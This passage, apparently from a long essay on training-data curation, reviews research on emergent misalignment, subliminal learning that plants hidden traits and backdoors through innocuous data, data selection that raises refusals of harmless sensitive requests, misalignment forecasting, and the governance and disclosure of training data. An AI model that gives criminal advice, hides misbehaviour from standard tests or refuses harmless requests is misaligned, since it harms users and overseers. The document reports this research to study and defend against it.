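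Models trained on secure code showed no such change. Another comparison used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version also behaved normally on the test questions. A filter that scanned only the code would have treated the two insecure-code datasets alike.

Betley and colleagues suspected that the stated purpose explains the code without implying that the assistant has bad intent. The odds calculation from the trading-charter experiment applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious assistant would put a flaw in 90% of its programs and a well-meaning one would accidentally put a flaw in 10%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by nine. If the user has asked for a flawed program, both assistants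 would supply one, so the flaw is no evidence of malice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any of the eight fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer is more likely to miss them.

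To find out why training on bad advice makes a model misbehave in other ways, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. One part, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained models. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens a bad character, along with its other habits, because this makes the advice easier to predict.

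Human-written text seems less dangerous than this might suggest. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the sources of such features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers with the same content did. This is consistent with the weak effect that Tice and colleagues found when they added stories about bad AIs. A curator should probably worry less about villains in novels than about wrong answers in post-training dialogues.

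### How far a harmless purpose helps

Developers have applied the idea of a harmless purpose in a technique called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed training requests to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour, such as code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. In four settings, models trained this way picked up less of the bad behaviour and still learned most of the intended skill.

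However, the bad behaviour can remain undetected by standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on insecure code written for educational purposes. GPT-4.1 did almost perfectly on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the researchers worded the questions like the requests in its training data. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

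Diluting the bad data can hide its effect too. When GPT-4o was trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat, it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but it gave them 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a code-like template. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model generally behaved well but gave some harmful answers when a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

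Nadaf didn't find the protective effect of an educational purpose in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while versions trained on the same code with an educational purpose gave them 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. These rates are too low to conclude that the educational purpose made things worse, but they suggest that it isn't a dependable safeguard.

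Repairing the damage seems easier than preventing it. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. Dubiński and colleagues found that 0.41% of answers to template questions were still misaligned after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation. A developer who knows about the problem can therefore remove most of it, so the greater danger is a dataset that nobody suspects.

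### Traits carried by numbers

A programmer could at least see that the code was insecure. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, even an expert reader would find nothing wrong with the data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed themselves:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
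2. Have it continue thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
5. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often says it's the cat. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this works as long as teacher and student share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that the effect is most consistent when they do.

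A shared origin matters because every model has accidental links between unrelated things. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites research in which certain numbers made a model slightly more likely to name certain animals, and vice versa. A teacher model with a preference for cats therefore produces slightly different numbers, and learning to reproduce them slightly increases the student model's preference for cats. A model with a different origin has different accidental links, so the same numbers don't have this effect on it.

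Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves a model's own weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Before training, 8.9% of their Qwen model's answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, that share rose to up to 50.4% at rank 32, but only 22.0% at rank 256. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

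The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. With a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, mentions of wolves reached 97.9%. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the figure was 13.0%. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and largely a product of LoRA settings.

*Subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right …*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes the part about rank. Its experiments suggest that training on more distinct examples strengthens the effect, while repeating the same 10,000 doesn't. In a second kind of experiment, the effect grew with rank. The effect's fragility is also limited reassurance for a company that uses the same system prompt in training and in its product.

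A love of wolves is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites other work in which students acquired backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Developers may also meet the shared-origin condition unintentionally. For example, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on advice that they had Claude write.

The version that should worry curators most uses existing, ordinary text. Aden-Ali and colleagues start from the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in post-training. They give a teacher model an instruction such as "You really love owls" and measure how much this increases its preference for the better answer in each pair. They then train a student model on the pairs with the largest increases, without the instruction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the method to answers from the question-and-answer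 site Stack Exchange, among other sources. It keeps the top 5% of the pairs for which the instruction increased the teacher's preference.

The student can acquire the owl preference from answers that have nothing to do with owls. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, selecting pairs this way can affect even a student with a different origin from the teacher's, so using unrelated models isn't a complete defence. Somebody who read the selected pairs one at a time would find nothing wrong with them, because they were all in the original dataset and the bias comes from which pairs the rule left out.

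Computers can sometimes detect hidden traits in data when readers can't. The same paper describes searching for a written instruction that accounts for the data, which partly recovers the trait. A curator could run this search on data from an untrusted supplier, but failing to find a trait wouldn't prove that the data has none.

### Selecting for quality and getting refusals

Aden-Ali and colleagues chose data in order to implant a trait. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, studied side effects of ordinary selection, with no such aim. They started with about 300,000 instructions and responses, including chat, maths, code and refusals of unsafe requests. From these they selected data to fine-tune a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using several common rules:

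- The "loss" rule picks examples that the model currently predicts badly.
- The "quality" rule picks examples that score well for things like clarity and completeness.
- The "diversity" rule picks examples that cover many subjects.

The table shows the results when each rule kept 10% of the data, measured in tokens. Drift is their overall measure of how far behaviour moved from that of the randomly trained model. All other figures are percentages or scores out of 100. The last row is a correction they propose.

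| Selection rule | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sycophancy errors | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 28.5 | 0.42 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 26.8 | 0.36 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 25.4 | 0.19 |
| Corrected | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 25.2 | 0.13 |

The loss and quality rules differ by only 0.8 points in task score, so a developer who looked only at that score would think they were interchangeable. But the model trained on "quality" data refused 8.2 points more of the harmful requests. It also refused 14.4% of harmless but sensitive requests, such as how to support a friend who self-harms, compared with 9.6% for the model trained on randomly selected data.

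Zeng and colleagues trace these changes to the selected data and say that the mix of examples predicts the direction of the change. Long answers were 68% more common in the quality selection than in the pool, and signs of refusal were 47% more common. But their table contains an exception to that prediction. Signs of refusal were also 25% more common in the loss selection, which would have led a curator to expect more refusals, yet the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on a random selection.

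Their correction changes the weights described earlier by penalising a selection whose behaviour differs from the pool's. It picks the set S that maximises

(total score of S) + λc(S) − ρ‖m(S) − m(pool)‖²,

where c(S) rewards broad coverage, m is the average of labelled features such as length, hedging and refusal, and λ and ρ set how much each term counts. Because the last term is squared, doubling the gap between S and the pool makes the penalty four times as large. Added to the quality rule, the correction lowered refusals of harmless requests from 14.4% to 10.5% and cost only 0.2 points of task score.

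It also undid most of the increase in refusals of harmful requests, lowering the rate from 85.1% to 81.9%. The penalty doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, because it treats the pool's mix of behaviour as the standard. Using that standard is also a value choice, and a rather arbitrary one, since the mix depends on which datasets somebody happened to combine. The correction will preserve flattery if the pool is full of it. A developer could replace m(pool) with a mix chosen for ethical reasons, and would then have to defend that choice openly. In either case the penalty covers only features that somebody thought to label, so it wouldn't detect a hidden trait such as a love of owls.

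This is one small study, with a single base model and three runs per rule. It gives error margins for the task scores but not for the refusal rates. The drift scores are hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues define drift in units of the normal variation between runs, so a total of 0.36 should mean less drift than chance usually produces. Either the changes in refusal are noise or the table uses a different scale. It is plausible without these numbers that models with equal task scores can behave differently, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the correction.

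### Forecasting the effect before training

These surprises would matter less if developers could predict them. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether anyone can. Its more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure significantly more common, beyond the drift that harmless training causes. To find the answers, they trained the models and tested each one with 200 multiple-choice questions per kind of failure.

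Forecasters were scored by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure appeared than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models that only read examples from the dataset and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to predict their own behaviour scored 0.448.

Chen and colleagues did much better, at 0.801, by combining four signals:

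- how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure, according to an AI model that searches it and writes a report for another to score
- the dataset's highest such score for any kind of failure
- how often the model failed in this way before training

The test used datasets the forecaster hadn't seen and models more capable than those it had learned from. Without the two signals that come from reading the dataset, the score fell to about 0.74. So reading a dataset does help predict what a model will learn from it, provided the reader looks for a general tendency to misbehave as well as the particular failure.

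The forecasts were less useful for cleaning data. In a labelled mixture, an ordinary AI filter found only 2% of the examples in which an assistant deliberately did poor work on coding tasks. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and adding the forecaster's signals raised it to only 21%.

Chen and colleagues then filtered 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. In their main comparison, training on data filtered with forecasts added the least misalignment on four models, though it tied with the ordinary filter on one of them. They also compared filtering with forecasts to deleting the same number of conversations at random. The figures below show how much training raised the share of misaligned answers, in percentage points.

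| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than forecast-based filtering. Most of the differences were tiny, because the conversations contained little to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of the data with flattering business advice, forecast-based filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

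Multiple-choice tests may also miss what happens in real conversations. In 1,500 longer simulated conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, the average score for worrying behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 2.91 with forecast-based filtering and 2.95 with none. That difference could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues say that forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to guide data curation. They tested only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time, and none of their datasets had a trait hidden in numbers, which a forecaster that works by reading the data would probably miss.

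Looking inside the model could give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which their tests detected no misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on particular questions before harmful fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on those questions afterward. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, which outside auditors and companies that rent a model often don't have.

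### What a reader can still tell

Some ethical objectives concern the document itself, and reading it is still the right way to apply them. A curator can see that a page names a patient or that its licence forbids reuse, whatever a model would learn from it. A document's content is also a fairly good guide to the detailed knowledge a model would learn from it, as the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* showed.

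Reading a dataset is better at finding reasons to reject it than at showing that a model trained on it will behave safely. Hidden mistakes in an assistant's replies are a good reason to reject the data, even if they only concern car maintenance, but the reviewer has to see the requests too. Even if every reply looks fine, the data may still carry a trait from the model that wrote it or the rule used to select it. Curators should therefore record which model wrote each synthetic text, what instructions it had, and how they chose the examples they kept.

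They should also train one copy of the model they plan to use on the selected data and another on the same amount of randomly chosen data, then compare the two to see what the selection changed. The tests should include questions worded like the training examples, since standard questions can miss misbehaviour that appears only in settings that resemble the training data. They should not train only on cases that resemble the tests, because Anthropic's models trained that way improved on the tests without behaving as well elsewhere.

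Suppose the developer that left out the self-harm forum collects 2,000 supportive replies from paid writers and keeps the 200 that score highest on a quality measure. If the measure favours long, cautious replies that refer people elsewhere, the model may learn to turn away someone who only wants to know what to say to a friend, even though a reader might approve of each of the 200 replies. The developer is more likely to discover this by asking the trained model what to say to a friend than by rereading the replies one at a time.

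## Who should set the objective and how outsiders can check it

A developer can find out what its data selection changed by comparing its model with one trained on randomly chosen data. It still has to decide whether the change is an improvement, and for a popular assistant that decision affects millions of people who had no part in it. Owning the computers entitles a company to build a product, but it is much less clear that it entitles the company to decide how those people get advice about grief or politics.

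One argument for letting developers set the objective is that they best understand what a dataset does to a model, but that knowledge doesn't settle whether the model should put honesty before comfort. Few members of the public would have guessed that training a model on bad car advice could lead it to suggest a bank robbery. People rely on doctors and lawyers for their greater knowledge, a comparison that *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) also draws for AI. But a patient tells her doctor what she wants from treatment and can go to another doctor. Hagendorff answers the charge of paternalism by saying that developers already build in values without asking anyone, but that doesn't settle which values should come first either.

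A developer has a better claim to set the objective if it publishes its values, as Anthropic does in its constitution. Users then know what the company is aiming for, and critics can object to a particular passage or notice when the company doesn't follow it. But publishing a document doesn't give anyone else the power to change it. OpenAI went a little further by surveying more than a thousand people worldwide about its equivalent document, the Model Spec. Laukkonen and colleagues report that OpenAI changed some passages where public opinion differed from its policy but rejected other proposals as too risky, so the company still made the final decisions.

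### Letting users choose

In *Beyond Bias and Compliance*, Gilbert, Brożek and Brożek (2023) argue that a system's values should come from the people who use it. They point out that OpenAI recruited a varied group to write training examples for GPT-3, but selected them partly for agreeing with its researchers about which speech was sensitive. They would instead show users which values the labels in a dataset reflect, and retrain the system on users' feedback. For example, if the doctors who labelled a set of lung scans ordered more biopsies than most, patients would learn this and could decide whether to accept the system's advice.

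This approach is attractive because people who disagree about religion or politics can each get a useful system without first settling their differences. But the white paper comes from daios, a start-up selling such a service, and reports no test of it. It calls the product "value-agnostic", which is hard to accept because giving users the final say is itself a moral position. Users also aren't the only people affected. A landlord could use a system trained on his values to write to his tenants, who would have no say in those values.

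### Selecting data for human flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also want users to choose, but they think developers should go further than removing harmful text and select text that helps people flourish. Developers would upsample considerate conversation and ethical writing from many cultures, and add synthetic examples where such text is scarce. They would also replace toxicity classifiers with filters that distinguish politeness from "genuine moral depth". The paper doesn't build or test such a filter.

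One objection is that people disagree more about flourishing than about harm. A painter might be poor, lonely and often miserable, but not want to live any other way. A filter that equates flourishing with happiness would give the painter's diary a low score. Filters based on satisfying desires or developing one's talents would probably score it highly. A filter based on a list of good things in life would find achievement but not friendship. Laukkonen and colleagues describe all four theories and decline to choose between them.

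Some who want AI to promote human flourishing accept that harm is easier to agree on than flourishing, but reply that people overlook how preventing harm also involves disputed values. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help run a factory farm more efficiently. They would let individuals and communities set their own goals for flourishing, with many institutions overseeing the results. A parent might buy a set of values for home schooling from an educational charity, for instance. They also think developers can start from values that recur across cultures, such as safety and close relationships, though they admit that even these aren't universal.

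The first reply shows that harm is disputed too, but not that it is disputed as much. Letting users choose is a better answer, but it works mainly for what developers can change after pretraining. Laukkonen and colleagues say that pretraining drives much of a model's later behaviour, and everyone who uses a base model shares its pretraining data. They also warn that any central attempt to define the good life collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism. That warning is hard to reconcile with their wish for developers to upsample good text in a dataset that one company puts together for everyone.

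### Voting on training data

If people have to share a dataset, they could decide together what goes into it. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to the whole development of an AI system. They propose giving people affected by the system a say in whether to build it, which data to collect and keep, how to label that data, which values to train the system towards and whether to release it. At present, a few people usually make these decisions.

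Nobody can vote on billions of documents, so Bachmann and colleagues propose that people vote on types of data, grouped by source, medium or content. Each voter would rate the types, and a formula would turn the ratings into target shares or weights. Voters could also list types to exclude.

The formula for combining votes strongly affects whose preferences the training data reflects. Suppose 100 people vote on part of a midtraining set. Sixty want encyclopaedias, thirty want online conversations and ten want transcripts of their own dialect, and each person's satisfaction equals the share their favourite type receives. Using only encyclopaedias gives a total satisfaction of 60, while dividing the data 60/30/10 gives 36 + 9 + 1 = 46. A rule that maximises total satisfaction would therefore choose only encyclopaedias and leave the other forty people with nothing, whereas a proportional rule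 would give the dialect speakers a tenth of the data.

Sometimes a vote has no clear winner. Suppose voters have three options for the self-harm forum: remove it, keep it, or replace it with messages from paid volunteers. They split into three equal groups:

- The first group prefers removing it, then replacing it, then keeping it.
- The second prefers replacing it, then keeping it, then removing it.
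- The third prefers keeping it, then removing it, then replacing it.

Two thirds of voters prefer removing the forum to replacing it, two thirds prefer replacing it to keeping it, and two thirds prefer keeping it to removing it. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can decide the result.

Whoever writes the ballot also has power, because its wording can change how people vote. Many people would vote to exclude "self-harm content" and to include "support for people in distress", though both describe posts on the same forum. After the vote, somebody still has to build a classifier to sort documents into these types, and it will make errors.

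Voting on exclusions is especially risky for minorities. A majority that dislikes reading about gay relationships could vote to remove the kind of pages that C4's word list removed by accident. Requiring a two-thirds majority would make that harder, but it would also make it harder for a small group to get abuse of its members removed. Bachmann and colleagues suggest rules that guarantee minorities some representation in the data. They also mention a veto that grows with a group's size, but for choosing a model's architecture. If voters on data had such a veto, a tenth of them could block roughly a tenth of the options. That would help a minority protect itself, but people hostile to the minority could use the same veto against its writing.

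Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide together which kinds of data developers may use, in addition to deciding individually about their own. A majority could reasonably ban training on forum posts that some writers would gladly share, but it shouldn't be able to permit training on the posts of writers who refuse, because a vote can't give consent on someone else's behalf.

Deliberation could make the votes better informed. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand people, chosen to reflect the population, to draft principles for a model. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, the model fine-tuned on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. Bachmann and colleagues object that the process offered no formal guarantees of fairness. A similar panel could settle a question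 about data by hearing from forum members and clinicians, reading a sample of what a filter would remove, and comparing models trained with and without the filter.

Bachmann and colleagues did not run such a panel, and they leave open who should count as a stakeholder, how much weight each should have, and how people without technical knowledge can form useful preferences. These are serious gaps for a model with users in a hundred countries. For now, a mixture of methods seems best. Users can choose an assistant's manner, experts can design the filter for weapons knowledge, and public panels can advise on the data everyone shares. People should still decide whether their own data is used.

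### Auditing the values in a dataset

Outsiders need a way to check whether the data serves the objective, whoever sets it. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the values in three public post-training datasets in *Value Imprint*. They drew up a list of seven values from papers in philosophy and related fields. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 examples from Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected answers. Their agreement on a trial set of 200 examples was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

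| Value | What it covers | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Facts for immediate use | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Learning for deeper understanding | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | Obligations to society and at work | 9.5% |
| Civility and tolerance | Decent behaviour towards others | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Emotional support and compassion | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | Health, safety and fulfilment | 5.9% |
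| Justice and rights | Respect for the rights of people and animals | 3.1% |

Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a classifier and ran it on all three datasets. When they checked 500 of its results, 84% were right. Wisdom and knowledge was the most common value in each dataset, making up 78% of OpenAI's WebGPT data, 67% of the Alpaca GPT-4 dataset and 34% of Anthropic's preferred answers. Justice and rights was the rarest, at 0.04%, 0.17% and 1.76% in the same order. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice or well-being badly.

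However, many of the labels seem to describe what a conversation is about rather than which values it teaches. A question about which branch of the US military is largest is labelled as wisdom. When a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, the assistant suggests changing the definition of "woman". Obi and colleagues cite this exchange as unethical content among the preferred answers, yet it is labelled as civility and tolerance. Many rude replies could therefore give a dataset a high civility score.

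A bigger problem with the audit of Anthropic's data is that it found the values in almost the same shares in the preferred and rejected answers, while models learn from the difference between the two. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the preferred set and 33.71% of the rejected set, and justice made up 1.76% of both. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each example. Since the two versions of a conversation usually differ only in the last reply, it may often have processed the same text for both.

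An audit like this can find subjects that a dataset barely covers, and reading the examples by hand can catch bad ones before training. Neither method can show which value a model will favour when two conflict. To learn more about that, auditors could label how each preferred answer differs from the rejected one, such as by being more honest or more deferential, but they would also have to test the trained model.

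### What developers have to disclose

Obi and colleagues could do their audit only because the datasets were public. For most commercial models, outsiders depend on what the developer discloses. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The current wording, archived in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also explain how the datasets further the system's purpose and what any cleaning was meant to achieve. The definitions in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) extend the duty to fine-tuning and to companies that substantially modify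 a system.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's AI data disclosure law, arguing that it reveals trade secrets and violates free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues (Insurance Journal, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision as of 28 November.

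In the European Union, Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty took effect in August 2025, and providers must use an official template, according to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The template covers every stage of training, but Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises it for accepting broad size ranges and asking for very little about licensed data. By March 2026 only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

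The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Enforcement in California looks weaker. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that California's law doesn't assign any agency to enforce it, and that penalties would probably be at most $2,500 per violation. A company that discloses its use of copyrighted books might face a far more expensive lawsuit. They compare California's disclosure rules to American food labels. In 1994 regulators tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and they later stopped random testing.

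Shen and colleagues also argue that the required summaries often don't give people the information they need. An author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs to search the dataset for it, and no current law requires developers to allow that. To check whether data is representative, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

### Why contents are not enough

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, thinks that even a detailed summary of a dataset's contents would miss what matters most, which is why the data is there and how to contest it. For example, the leading companies run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages the crawlers collect first. Orr adds that dataset creators make many decisions as they go and later describe them as a tidy sequence, which hides the points where they could have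 chosen differently.

Current disclosures support his complaint. Orr notes that OpenAI's disclosure lists public web pages, licensed data, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similar lists from Mistral and Google. But California's law does require developers to give some reasons, namely the purpose of their datasets and of any cleaning. A developer could probably meet the cleaning requirement, though, with a sentence such as "We removed self-harm content to improve safety". A reader couldn't tell from this whether the filter had also removed pleas for help, or whether the model had become any safer.

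To judge whether a selection served its stated goal, an outsider would need:

1. The goal, stated precisely enough that the selection could fail to meet it, with a record of who set it, when, and any later changes.
2. The full rule, including the proxy, the classifier or word list, the thresholds, the weights and any instructions for writing synthetic documents.
3. The amount of data each step removed or added, with error rates for the groups it was most likely to affect.
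4. The alternatives the developer considered, and its reasons for rejecting them.
5. Test results for the trained model and for a comparison model trained on the same amount of randomly selected data.

An outside auditor would also need samples of the data, but these don't have to be large. In the earlier example of a filter, about 85% of the documents it removed were harmless. An auditor could estimate that figure to within about 3.5 percentage points by reading 400 removed documents chosen at random. Harmful documents that the filter missed made up only 0.11% of the documents it kept, so a random sample of 400 would probably contain none, and the auditor would have to test the filter on known harmful examples instead. The auditor should draw the samples, since a developer could pick flattering ones.

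Some of this material shouldn't be public. A list of terms from a biological weapons filter could help people trying to build such weapons, and publishing forum posts would expose their writers again. An independent auditor could examine it in confidence and publish the error rates and an explanation of any failures.
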